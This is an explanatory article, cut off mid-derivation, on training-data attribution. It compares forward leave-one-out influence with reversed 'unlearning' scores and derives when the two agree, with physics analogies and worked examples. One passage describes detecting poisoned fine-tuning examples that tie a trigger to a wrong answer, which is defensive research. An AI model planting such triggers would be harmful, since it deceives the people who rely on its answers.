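# When Reversing the Direction of Influence Estimation Gives Faithful Training-Data Attributions

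## What the two directions of attribution measure

Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour to its training data. A typical task starts with one output, such as a generated paragraph or picture, and ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to it. Researchers use these rankings to find mislabelled or poisoned examples, select training data and identify the corpora behind toxic text. The rankings could also guide the division of royalties from generated music tracks, according to *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026).

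The *query* is the output, test example or evaluation set whose causes a researcher wants to find. Most attribution methods run forwards, from a training example to the query. They estimate how the model would have done on the query if it had been trained without that example. In early 2024 two groups independently proposed running the calculation backwards. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, made a language model unlearn a test set, such as a collection of toxic sentences, and then measured how much worse the model had become on each of its training datasets. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, proposed the same reversal for single examples and groups. They hypothesized that the influence of training data on test data correlates with the influence of test data on training data. Wang, Hertzmann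 and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, followed in June with a version for image generators.

Serrà and colleagues call this family of methods "mirrored unlearning" and point out that unlearning an output does not show that a training example caused it. The case for the method depends on the two directions agreeing, so it is important to know what each one measures.

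### Parameters, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called *parameters* and usually written θ. A large language model has billions of them. The *loss* measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, it is the average negative log-probability of the tokens (word pieces) in a text, so a text that the model assigns high probability has a low loss. For a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, it is typically the error in predicting the noise added to an image. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small across the whole training set.

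The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. *Gradient descent* moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, so the loss falls. Training consists of many such steps, usually on small random batches of data. *Gradient ascent* steps the other way, so the loss rises, and is the standard way to make a trained model *unlearn* something. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, which records how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. Where this curvature is high, the training data constrain the parameters tightly, so a small change to the objective barely shifts them, whereas the same change can shift them a long way where the curvature is low.

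Computing a loss takes one *forward pass*, in which the example runs through the network from input to output. Computing a gradient also takes a *backward pass*, which works back from the loss to every parameter and needs the intermediate results of the forward pass kept in memory. The reversed approach is appealing mainly because of this difference in computation and memory.

### The forward counterfactual

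The claim that training example *i* caused a behaviour is about the model that the same training process would have produced without *i*. The direct way to check is to train that model. Resemblance between an example and an output is weaker evidence, because a very similar example may have made no difference if dozens of others carried the same information. Wang and colleagues therefore treat retraining from scratch as the "gold standard".

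Let *L(q; θ)* be the loss on the query *q* of a model with parameters θ. Let θ be the result of training on all the data, and θ₋ᵢ the result of training without example *i*. The *forward counterfactual* is

$$F_i = L(q;\theta_{-i}) - L(q;\theta).$$

A positive value means the model does worse on the query without *i*, so *i* supported the behaviour. A negative value means *i* worked against it. The definition also applies to whole datasets, but removing a large dataset shortens the training if every remaining example still gets the same number of passes. Isonuma and Titov avoid this by training each model on the reduced data for as many steps as the full model, so that the score reflects the kind of data removed rather than its quantity.

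Retraining is also random. Two runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different initial parameters or process the data in a different order. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual is a distribution over models. On that view, *F* is best treated as an average over many runs. They argue that fixing the random seed does not solve the problem, because removing one example can change when every later example appears, and chaotic training can then lead to very different parameters. Ko and colleagues note that the variation between runs is often larger than the effect of removing a single example. Experiments on neural networks therefore tend to remove groups of examples.

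The other obstacle is the number of retrainings. Finding *F* for every example takes one retraining per example, and that ignores how examples combine. The Shapley value, from game theory, would account for combinations by averaging an example's contribution over every possible subset of the data. However, *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, points out that this would take 2^n training runs for a dataset of n examples. For twenty examples, that is about a million runs. Practical methods therefore estimate *F* without retraining. The best known, the *influence function*, uses the gradients of the query and the example and the inverse of the Hessian.

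Two attribution scores can differ even when both are calculated exactly, because "influence" can refer to several quantities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separate three choices: which behaviour to measure, how to change the training data, and what process turns that change into a new model. They tested these choices on a simple classifier of clothing images whose training has a single best solution, which let them compute accurate reference rankings. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of increasing their weight by a finite amount. The ranking from a single gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking implied by re-optimising the model after an infinitesimal change in weight.

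The choice of behaviour matters just as much. *F* uses the query's loss, which is only a stand-in for what the user cares about. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on data in which some poisoned examples tied a trigger to a wrong answer, then looked for the poison with a gradient-based method. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, the method scored 0.48 when they measured the loss over the model's whole response and 0.87 when they measured only the model's score for the answer token. Most of a response is explanation, and averaging over it dilutes the part that the poison changed. The reverse direction has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose which quantity the unlearning should increase.

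### Two reversed scores

Reversal swaps the roles of query and example. The query was usually never in the training data, because the model itself generated it, so there is nothing to delete. Wang and colleagues instead treat it as a "negative" data point: they keep the ordinary training objective and subtract the query's loss from it. Re-optimising the model on this new objective, and reading off the loss on each training example, gives the *exact reversed score*:

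$$\theta_{-q} = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_j L(j;\theta) - L(q;\theta)\Big], \qquad R_i = L(i;\theta_{-q}) - L(i;\theta).$$

The sum over the training examples *j* is the *retention term*. It keeps the model fitted to its training data while the subtracted loss drives up the loss on the query. If the loss on example *i* rises along with the loss on the query, the score is positive, which is interpreted to mean that *i* supported the behaviour. A positive score has the same meaning in both directions.

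Re-optimising a large model for every query takes a lot of compute, so most methods compute a *practical reversed score*. They take a few steps of gradient ascent on the query, run a forward pass over the training data, and subtract the old losses from the new ones. Isonuma and Titov take five steps, each on a batch of all 256 test examples. Ko and colleagues also take a small number of plain ascent steps. Neither method has a retention term, so the model stays near its starting point only because the update is short. Wang and colleagues come closer to the exact version. They replace the sum over the training data with a penalty on moving the parameters that matter most for that data, identified using an approximation to the curvature called the Fisher information matrix. Serrà and colleagues keep the actual training loss in the objective and stop once the loss on the query is close to that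 of an untrained network.

A very small model shows how the quantities relate. Suppose a model with one parameter θ is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number *x* is (*x* − θ)². Training sets θ to the mean, 3, so a query of 5 has a loss of 4. Leaving out the 6 moves θ to 1.5 and raises the query's loss to 12.25, so the forward counterfactual for the 6 is +8.25. For the exact reversed score, subtracting the query's loss from the training objective and solving again gives θ = 2, which raises the loss on the 6 from 9 to 16. For the practical score, one gradient ascent step of size 0.1 on the query's loss moves θ from 3 to 2.6.

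| Training example | Forward counterfactual | Exact reversed score | Practical reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −1.44 |
| 2 | −1.75 | −1.00 | −0.64 |
| 6 | +8.25 | +7.00 | +2.56 |

The signs and the order agree in all three columns, but the sizes do not. The signs can easily stop agreeing, because plain ascent on the query keeps pushing θ down with nothing to stop it. Once θ falls below 1, the loss on the 2 is higher than it was at the start, so the practical score for that example turns positive even though the example works against the query.

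Published scores use different sign conventions. Ko and colleagues formally define forward influence as the query's loss with the training example minus its loss without it, and reversed influence as the change in the example's loss when the query is added to the training set. A supporting example gets a negative score under both definitions. Their algorithm uses gradient ascent on the query's loss, which makes the same example's score positive. They prefer ascent because a well-trained model already has a low loss on a query that resembles its training data, so descent would change the losses only slightly. In their experiments, however, the two performed similarly.

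Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use both directions in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train one copy of the model towards the query and another away from it, then score each training example by the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the ranking mixes examples that supported the output with examples that opposed it. In the three-number model, such a score would rank the 1 second, even though it opposes the query most strongly.

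### What reversal saves

A gradient-based forward method needs a backward pass for every training example, and a retraining method needs a whole training run. Reversal needs a backward pass only for the query, plus a forward pass for each training example. Ko and colleagues found that computing gradients for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, took up to 10.92 times as long as inference and used 5.36 times the memory. Since a training set is typically far larger than the set of queries under study, computing gradients only for the queries saves a lot of time. When attributing to whole datasets, Isonuma and Titov need one unlearning run in reverse, while unlearning each training dataset separately would take one run per dataset.

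The comparison changes when there are many queries, because a reversed method produces a different unlearned model for each query and has to go through the training data again each time. Gradients of the training examples can be reused. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) use random projection to compress the gradient of each example in a 160-billion-token corpus to about 65,000 numbers, which they store once and use for every later query.

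By a rough calculation, reversal is faster than storing gradients for up to nine queries and slower from the tenth. If a forward pass takes one unit of time, a gradient takes 10.92. Storing gradients therefore takes 10.92 units per training example, once, while reversal takes one unit per example for the original model and one more for every query. The calculation leaves out the time for unlearning and for comparing gradients, and it uses the largest ratio that Ko and colleagues measured, so the real crossover may come sooner. It also leaves out the considerable storage that gradients need. At 65,000 numbers per passage, the 365 million passages in the corpus of Chang and colleagues would need about 24 trillion numbers. Reversal has a clear advantage for someone who has no stored gradients and wants to investigate a few outputs, or one evaluation set treated as a single query.

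Even a single query can require too much computation on the largest corpora. The two-model method of Berdoz and colleagues takes two full passes over the training data, which they call impractical for industrial models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) instead proposes doing the heavy computation during model preparation, leaving only two forward evaluations per query.

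### How researchers check the scores

When the models are small enough, researchers compute scores in both directions for the same examples and correlate them. The *Pearson correlation* is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation, and a few extreme scores can dominate it. *Spearman's rank correlation* applies the same formula to the examples' positions in the two rankings, so it depends only on the order of the scores. It can be low when many examples have nearly equal scores, because their order is then close to arbitrary.

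The *leave-k-out test* checks a ranking against retraining without requiring a forward counterfactual for every example. Researchers delete the *k* top-ranked examples, retrain the model from scratch, and check whether it does worse on the query, ideally by more than after deleting *k* random examples. Wang and colleagues train a separate model for each query and each attribution method, which is why such tests rarely cover many queries. For language models, *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a version of the test with planted falsehoods, such as training data in which Canada replaces Italy. It removes the ten top-ranked examples per entity and measures how often the retrained model still gives the false answer.

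A leave-k-out test measures the effect of removing the top-ranked examples as a group, so it cannot show whether the individual attributions are the right size or whether the lower ranks are in order. The effects of removing examples one at a time also need not add up to the effect of removing them together. If two examples carry the same information, deleting either one may change almost nothing while deleting both changes a lot.

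The *tail-patch score* needs no retraining. In the original version, Chang and colleagues train the finished model for one more step on a single top-ranked example and record the change in the probability of the query's target text. They average this change over the top ten examples. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a variant that takes one step on a batch of the *k* top-ranked examples. A large increase shows that the examples can still push the model towards the behaviour, but not that the behaviour would have been absent without them, since adding an example at the end of training is a different intervention from removing it at the start.

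The tail-patch score has a further weakness when it is used to evaluate reversed methods. A small training step on an example changes the query's loss in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, and a small ascent step on the query changes the example's loss in proportion to the same inner product. With plain gradient steps, the score therefore partly repeats the calculation that produced the ranking, so a good score is weaker evidence than a successful leave-k-out test.

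## Why the two directions agree for small changes at a trained optimum

In the three-number model, the forward counterfactual for the 6 was 8.25 and the exact reversed score was 7. The gap nearly vanishes when both changes are small. Taking away 1% of the weight on the 6 raises the query's loss by 0.04023, and subtracting 1% of the query's loss raises the loss on the 6 by 0.04018. The two effects differ by about 0.1%, compared with 15% before, and both approach four times the fraction as it shrinks. The effects of small changes also nearly match in any model trained to a well-behaved minimum, however many parameters it has, because both effects are second derivatives of a single function.

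### The proof

Give every item *a* an extra weight ε_a, where *a* runs over all the training examples and also the query. Let V be the lowest value that the reweighted training objective can reach:

$$V(\varepsilon)=\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_j L(j;\theta)+\sum_a \varepsilon_a L(a;\theta)\Big].$$

Let θ(ε) denote the parameters that reach this minimum. In ordinary training, every extra weight is zero. Setting the extra weight of example *i* to −1 deletes that example, which gives the forward counterfactual. Setting the query's extra weight to −1 gives the objective used for the exact reversed score. Both directions are therefore changes to the same objective.

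A small increase in ε_a changes V in two ways. It adds a little of the loss on *a*, and it moves the minimising parameters. The movement has no first-order effect on V, because the objective is flat at its minimum. What remains is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \varepsilon_a}=L(a;\theta(\varepsilon)),$$

a result known as the *envelope theorem*. So the loss on any item, measured at the optimum, is a slope of V. Differentiating again with respect to the weight of another item *b* shows how the loss on *a* responds to the weight of *b*. For a smooth function the order of differentiation makes no difference, and so

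$$\frac{\partial L(a;\theta(\varepsilon))}{\partial \varepsilon_b}=\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial \varepsilon_b\,\partial \varepsilon_a}=\frac{\partial L(b;\theta(\varepsilon))}{\partial \varepsilon_a}.$$

This equality is an instance of *reciprocity*, in which the effect of a source at A measured at B equals the effect of a source at B measured at A. If *a* is the query and *b* is a training example, changing the example's weight has the same effect on the query's loss as changing the query's weight has on the example's loss.

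The size of the effect follows from the condition that the gradient of the reweighted objective is zero at the minimum. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the two losses at the trained parameters, and H the Hessian of the training objective. If ε_b rises slightly, the parameters have to move until the curvature cancels the new gradient, so H(∂θ/∂ε_b) + g_b = 0. Solving for the movement and multiplying by g_a gives

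$$\frac{\partial L(a;\theta(\varepsilon))}{\partial \varepsilon_b}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-g_a^{\top}H^{-1}g_b.$$

This is the influence function. The gradient g_b is the push that item *b* exerts on the parameters, H⁻¹ converts the push into a movement (a large one where the curvature is low), and g_a converts the movement into a change in the loss on *a*. Both counterfactuals change a weight by −1, so to first order

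$$F_i\approx R_i\approx g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

In the three-number model, H is 6, the gradient for the training example 6 is −6, and the gradient for the query is −4. The formula gives 24/6 = 4, which is the factor of four found above. For the 1 and the 2, it gives −2.67 and −1.33. The actual scores for the 6 are much larger than 4 because deleting one of three examples is a big change, and the second-order terms that the formula omits differ between the two directions.

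Ko and colleagues derive the same equality with a shorter argument. They write out the influence function once for removing a training example and once for adding the query, and the two expressions are equal because a Hessian is symmetric. They make a similar argument for TracIn, which sums inner products of gradients over checkpoints saved during training. These arguments establish only that two approximations give the same answer in both directions. That is weak support for reversal on its own, because an inner product of gradients is symmetric even when it predicts the result of retraining badly. The argument from V is about the re-optimised models themselves, so it supports reversal directly wherever its assumptions hold.

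### What the proof assumes

The losses must have continuous second derivatives near the optimum. The output of a rectified linear unit has a kink at zero, so networks built from these units meet this condition only away from the kinks.

The trained parameters must also be at a non-degenerate minimum, where the gradient of the training objective is zero and the curvature is positive in every direction. Ko and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the loss is strictly convex, so it has at most one minimum. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that a local minimum is enough, because if the Hessian is invertible there, then for weights close to the original ones exactly one minimum lies nearby, and it moves smoothly as the weights change. V is then the minimum within this neighbourhood. The result describes how one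 solution shifts, and retraining from a new starting point may lead to a different one.

Large networks often fail this condition. If training stops early, the gradient is not zero, and applying the envelope theorem wrongly drops a term. Flat directions are a separate problem. When a network's output depends on two parameters only through their product, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so there is no single best setting and the Hessian has no inverse. Kreer and colleagues point out that deep networks generally have non-invertible Hessians. The usual remedy is *damping*, which replaces H with H + γI, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a small positive number. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the objective, where θ* stands for the trained parameters. Since the penalty is part of the objective in both directions, the proof still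 holds. However, the counterfactual has changed, because the equality now concerns models penalized for moving away from θ* rather than models retrained freely.

The last assumption is that, for each item, the researcher reweights and measures the same function. For the query, this can be any smooth function of the parameters, such as the log-probability of one answer token, because a small multiple of it can be added to the training objective. Accuracy does not qualify because it jumps when a prediction flips and has zero slope everywhere else. A reader's rating of a few sampled outputs does not qualify either, so the researcher has to unlearn a smooth substitute, and reciprocity then holds only for that substitute. The same requirement applies to the training examples. If fine-tuning computed the loss on the responses alone but the reversed score uses the loss on prompts and responses together,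 the score measures a different function from the one that deleting an example removes.

The retention term matters because it penalizes parameter changes more in directions where the training loss has higher curvature, which produces the factor H⁻¹ in the proof. A plain gradient ascent step on the query omits this factor, so it scores training examples only by the inner product g_i^⊤g_q. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). One training example has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 0.5). The ascent step gives the first example twice the score of the second. The influence function gives them scores of 0.1 and 5, so the second example's score is fifty times the first's.

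### The adjoint method and reversal

Engineers have long used the *adjoint method* to calculate backwards how a simulation's output depends on its inputs. It closely resembles reversed attribution but relies on a different fact, and it works in cases where reversal fails.

Take a linear system A u = s, in which the vector s is a source, u is the system's response and q^⊤u is the measurement of interest. The source might be heat applied at various points of an object, with u the resulting temperatures and q picking out one thermometer. Testing many sources directly requires solving the system once for each. The adjoint method instead solves A^⊤v = q, which has the same matrix transposed and the measurement in place of the source. Then

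$$q^{\top}u=(A^{\top}v)^{\top}u=v^{\top}Au=v^{\top}s.$$

Once v is known, the measurement for any source is the inner product of v with that source. *Sensitivity Analysis with Adjoint Operators*, a teaching text, interprets the entries of v as sensitivity coefficients, one for each uncertain input. This approach can greatly reduce the computation. *Adjoint method for sensitivities* describes a case in which one adjoint solve replaces a separate solve for every parameter.

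This identity holds for every invertible matrix A. Reversed attribution does something else: it leaves the system as it is and swaps the source with the measurement, which means solving A w = q and reading off s^⊤w. The result is the same for every choice of source and measurement only if A is symmetric. Let

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad s=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix},\qquad q=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

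| Calculation | System to solve | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | A u = s | u = (0.5, 0) | q^⊤u = 0 |
| Adjoint | A^⊤v = q | v = (0, 1) | v^⊤s = 0 |
| Swapped | A w = q | w = (−0.5, 1) | s^⊤w = −0.5 |

The adjoint calculation recovers the forward answer, but the swapped one does not. Replacing the 0 in A with a 1 makes the matrix symmetric, and all three calculations then give −1.

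In attribution, the Hessian H takes the place of A. Standard influence-function methods do the adjoint calculation by solving H v = g_q once per query and then taking the inner product of v with the gradient g_i of each training example. Because H is symmetric, subtracting a small multiple of the query's loss from the training objective and re-optimising the model moves the parameters along the same v. Unlearning the query therefore performs the adjoint solve, and comparing each training example's loss before and after estimates g_i^⊤v without computing g_i.

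The shortcut requires a single objective. Suppose one learner picks *x* to minimise x² + xy while another picks *y* to minimise y²/2. At equilibrium, the learners' gradients with respect to their own variables, 2x + y and y, are both zero. The matrix of these gradients' derivatives, called the Jacobian, is the A of the example. Its off-diagonal entries come from two different losses, so they need not be equal. Disturbing the second learner enough to raise *y* by 1 lowers *x* by 0.5, but disturbing the first learner has no effect on *y* because the second loss does not contain *x*.

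Generative adversarial networks have this structure because an image generator and a classifier train against each other with separate losses. Distillation has it too, since a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Deleting an example from the teacher's data can change the student, but making the student unlearn something does not change the teacher. Ordinary unlearning runs only the original system, whereas an adjoint calculation uses the transposed Jacobian and so could still trace the student's behaviour to the teacher's data. Researchers can also carry an adjoint back through the steps of a whole training run.

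### Reciprocity in physics

Structural engineers rely on the same symmetry. A weight at point C of a beam makes the beam sag at point D by the same amount that it would sag at C if the weight were moved to D. This holds even if the beam has an irregular shape and sags much more at one point than at the other. *Maxwell's Reciprocal Theorem* (2016), an introduction to James Clerk Maxwell's work, notes that the rule applies to any linear elastic body and also to rotations caused by twisting forces.

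LibreTexts' *Maxwell Betti Law of Reciprocal Deflections* derives the law by loading a structure in two different orders. Let δ₁₂ be the deflection at point 1 due to a load P₂ at point 2, and define the other deflections in the same way. Applying P₁ first does work of ½P₁δ₁₁. Adding P₂ then does work of ½P₂δ₂₂, while P₁ does further work of P₁δ₁₂ because point 1 deflects again. The opposite order gives the same ½P₁δ₁₁ and ½P₂δ₂₂, plus P₂δ₂₁. The structure ends in the same state either way, so the totals are equal and P₁δ₁₂ = P₂δ₂₁. If the loads are equal, then δ₁₂ = δ₂₁.

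The beam's elastic energy corresponds to the model's training objective, and its stiffness corresponds to the Hessian. Reweighting an example pushes on the parameters as a load pushes on a beam, and the resulting change in another loss corresponds to the deflection at another point. Both systems are symmetric because the stored energy of the beam and V for the model depend on the final loads or weights, not on the order in which they were applied. In 1872, the mathematician Enrico Betti extended Maxwell's rule from two single loads to two sets of loads. Similarly, reciprocity in attribution also holds between a group of training examples and an evaluation set, as long as the changes in weight are small.

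A beam at rest has settled into a state of minimum energy. Reciprocity is harder to establish for a system in which something keeps flowing. In a circuit made of two metals, a temperature difference drives an electric current and an electric current carries heat. If J₁ and J₂ are the flows of charge and heat, and X₁ and X₂ the electrical and thermal forces behind them, then for small forces

$$J_1=M_{11}X_1+M_{12}X_2,\qquad J_2=M_{21}X_1+M_{22}X_2.$$

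William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1854 that the two cross-effects are equal, in a form equivalent to M₁₂ = M₂₁. Measurements supported this, but no one could derive it from accepted principles. Onsager (1931), in *Reciprocal Relations in Irreversible Processes. I*, showed why thermodynamics alone could not establish the equality: the second law requires only that the flows produce entropy, and flows with unequal cross-effects can do that too.

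Onsager added the principle of microscopic reversibility, which is that at equilibrium every molecular motion happens as often as its reverse. He illustrated it with a substance that can take three forms, each able to turn into either of the others. The amounts stay constant as long as each form gains as much as it loses, which is possible even if molecules circulate steadily from form 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Chemists impose the stricter condition of *detailed balance*, under which form 1 turns into form 2 as often as 2 turns into 1, and likewise for the other pairs. Suppose the three forms are present in equal amounts and molecules move from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 at twice the rate they move in the opposite direction. The amounts never change, but a little extra of form 1 turns into form 2 twice as fast as a little extra of form 2 turns into form 1. Detailed balance rules this out,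 and Onsager showed that its three equations correspond to the symmetry of the cross-effects.

He also identified where the symmetry ends. The shape of certain crystals would allow heat to spread from a warm centre in spirals if the cross-effects were unequal, but two physicists who looked for the spirals with sensitive instruments found none. The spirals do appear in a metal plate in a magnetic field, because the field deflects moving charges so that they no longer retrace their paths when their velocities reverse. Asadchy, Mirmoosa and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tutorial on electromagnetic nonreciprocity and its origins* that equality returns if the experimenter reverses the field when swapping the source and the detector. This corresponds to the adjoint method, in which the calculation in the other direction also uses a different system from the original.

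The same tutorial warns against mistaking a difference in measurement for a failure of reciprocity. A lamp and a detector on opposite sides of a one-way mirror give the same reading after trading places. The mirror seems to pass light in only one direction because the person in the bright room sees mostly their own reflection. Similarly, a forward score based on accuracy and a reversed score based on loss may disagree even when the model satisfies every condition of the proof.

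Maxwell's theorem requires only a settled state that minimises an energy, and V has the same requirement. Onsager's theorem concerns rates of flow, and the three-form example shows that a steady state is not sufficient for it. An attribution score that depends on the path of training, and not only on the final parameters, therefore needs more than a minimum to be reciprocal.

An argument much like the one about V also gives Onsager's symmetry near equilibrium. In *Modeling of biomolecular machines in non-equilibrium steady states*, Speck (2021) writes the response coefficients as second derivatives of a single potential with respect to the driving forces, so they are symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. He also shows that the coefficients are proportional to the covariances of the system's random fluctuations when nothing is driving it. We can therefore learn how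 strongly one flow responds to the force that drives another by watching how the two flows fluctuate together.

### Averages over many models

Kreer and colleagues apply the fluctuation idea to neural networks. They replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters, in which settings with a low training loss are more likely. The *Bayesian influence* of an example on the query is the rate at which the query's average loss changes as the example's weight rises. The counterpart of V is

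$$W(\varepsilon)=-\log\int \exp\Big(-\sum_j L(j;\theta)-\sum_a\varepsilon_a L(a;\theta)\Big)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where π is a prior distribution over the parameters. The first derivative of W with respect to ε_a is the average loss on *a*, and the second derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial^2 W}{\partial\varepsilon_a\,\partial\varepsilon_b}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(a;\theta),L(b;\theta)\big).$$

If models that do badly on a training example also tend to do badly on the query, the covariance between the two losses is positive, and giving the example more weight lowers the query's average loss. Covariance is symmetric, so the two directions of influence agree exactly for small changes in weight. The formula contains no inverse Hessian, and flat directions in parameter space cause no problem as long as the distribution does not spread along them without limit. Kreer and colleagues prevent this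 with a bell-shaped prior centred on the trained parameters.

When the minimum is non-degenerate and there are plenty of data, the distribution is close to a bell curve around the minimum, and the leading term of the Bayesian influence is the older formula, −g_a^⊤H⁻¹g_b. If the prior is centred on the trained model, the leading term is the damped version of that formula. The next term involves the curvatures of the two individual losses and is also symmetric. However, deleting an example is a finite change, so equal derivatives do not guarantee that deletion has equal effects in both directions.

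Kreer and colleagues sample models by taking noisy gradient steps around the trained model, with a pull back towards it. At each step they record the losses on all the training examples and queries, then compute the covariances of these losses. Every step needs forward passes over both sets, but scoring doesn't require a separate gradient for each example. Retraining can check the accuracy of the estimated scores, but their symmetry can't, because they are symmetric even if the sampling is poor.

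For an image classifier with about two million parameters, Kreer and colleagues retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of the data and correlated the resulting query losses with the losses predicted from the scores. They repeated this with five random seeds. Bayesian influence did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading method that approximates the Hessian layer by layer. It was somewhat better on small subsets and slightly worse on large ones, and it took around five times as long. For both methods, the correlations varied substantially with the seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the test may be unreliable, or that influence functions in general may fail to capture the true effect of individual examples. If the second explanation is right, the two directions could agree perfectly and still fail to predict the results of retraining.

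The results were worse for a 14-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Bayesian influence had an average correlation of 0.110, even after a wide search for good sampling settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain inner product of gradients with no correction for curvature. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the three methods predicted retraining well. Kreer and colleagues attribute their method's low score to the difficulty of sampling language models properly.

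On larger language models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues compared only the compute the methods needed and the plausibility of their results. Bayesian influence was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models when scoring 400 training passages, and it linked words to their translations and numerals to their spellings. These links are reasonable but do not show what would happen if the passages were missing. For a picture of a lemon, Bayesian influence scored training images of oranges as helping the classifier, while EK-FAC scored them as hurting it. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, since oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another.

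## How finite changes break the agreement

Reciprocity is exact for infinitesimal changes, but deletion and unlearning both make larger ones. Deleting an example removes all of its weight, and an unlearning run has to move the model far enough to change the loss measurably. The next terms in the expansion of V describe these larger changes, and those terms differ between the two directions. This difference can reverse the ranking of two examples even if the model has a single minimum and the optimiser finds it exactly.

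### The second-order terms

Let subscripts on V stand for derivatives at the trained optimum. V_q is then the loss on the query, V_qi is its rate of change with the weight of example *i*, and V_qii shows how that rate itself changes with the weight of *i*. Deleting *i* sets its extra weight to −1, so the forward counterfactual expands as

$$F_i=-V_{qi}+\tfrac12 V_{qii}-\dots$$

In the other direction, suppose a researcher subtracts *s* times the query's loss from the training objective and re-optimises. The exact reversed score has *s* = 1. For any weight, the loss on *i* changes by

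$$R_i(s)=-s\,V_{iq}+\tfrac12 s^2\,V_{iqq}-\dots$$

Dividing this by *s* puts it on the same scale as F_i. The leading terms are equal by reciprocity, but the next terms generally differ because the one for removal involves a second derivative with respect to the training example's weight, while the one for unlearning involves a second derivative with respect to the query's weight.

Differentiating the condition for a minimum a second time gives a formula for these terms. Let d_a = −H⁻¹g_a, the rate at which the parameters move as the weight of item *a* rises. Let H_a be the Hessian of the loss on *a* alone, and T the third derivative of the training objective, which records how H changes as the parameters move. Then

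$$V_{abc}=d_b^{\top}H_a d_c+d_a^{\top}H_b d_c+d_a^{\top}H_c d_b+T[d_a,d_b,d_c].$$

For the two directions this becomes

$$V_{qii}=d_i^{\top}H_q d_i+2\,d_q^{\top}H_i d_i+T[d_q,d_i,d_i],$$
$$V_{iqq}=d_q^{\top}H_i d_q+2\,d_i^{\top}H_q d_q+T[d_i,d_q,d_q].$$

Each part of V_qii corrects a different simplification in the influence function. The part with H_q accounts for the curvature of the query's loss, since the slope at the trained parameters does not fully predict how the loss changes over a longer move. The part with H_i accounts for the curvature that the deleted example contributed to the training objective. Without it, the objective is less curved, so the parameters move further than H⁻¹ predicts. The part with T accounts for how the training objective's curvature changes as the parameters move.

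In V_iqq, the query and the training example swap roles. Unlearning the query removes some of its curvature from the objective but keeps the training example's. If the query is a copy of the training example, the two directions agree exactly, because deleting the training example and subtracting the query give the same objective. Otherwise, they agree beyond first order only by coincidence.

### A three-point example

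In a simple example, a model predicts *y* = θ*x*, and its loss is half the squared residual. The training points are A (3, 2.8), B (1, 0) and C (1, 2.6), and the best fit is θ = 1. With this fit, the loss on the query (1, 0.5) is 0.125.

Without A, the best fit is θ = 1.3 and the query's loss rises to 0.320, so the forward counterfactual for A is +0.195. Subtracting the query's loss from the training objective, instead of removing A, moves the best fit to θ = 1.05 and raises the loss on A from 0.020 to 0.061, so A's reversed score is +0.041. The table also gives the scores for an unlearning weight of 0.1, divided by 0.1 to make them comparable.

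| Training example | Removal | Unlearning, weight 1 | Unlearning, weight 0.1 | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.195 | +0.041 | +0.028 | +0.027 |
| B | +0.055 | +0.051 | +0.046 | +0.045 |
| C | −0.067 | −0.079 | −0.073 | −0.073 |

Removal ranks A far ahead of B, but unlearning ranks B ahead of A. Reducing the weight makes A's score worse because the reversed scores converge to the influence function, which also ranks B ahead of A.

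The second-order terms explain only part of the gap. T is zero here because the losses are quadratic. Adding the second-order term for A brings the unlearning estimate to 0.039, close to the actual 0.041. The same correction brings the removal estimate only to 0.051, about a quarter of the actual 0.195. Most of the effect of removing A comes from higher-order terms, which are large because A supplies most of the curvature.

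### Leverage

The total curvature in the example is 3² + 1² + 1² = 11, and A contributes 9 of it. A's share, 9/11, is its *leverage*. B and C each have a leverage of 1/11. In their lecture slides *Instance explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) define leverage in linear regression as the rate at which the prediction for an example changes with that example's own label. If A's label rose by 0.11, the model's prediction for A would rise by 0.09.

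In linear regression, deleting example *i* moves the parameters by

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta=\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i},$$

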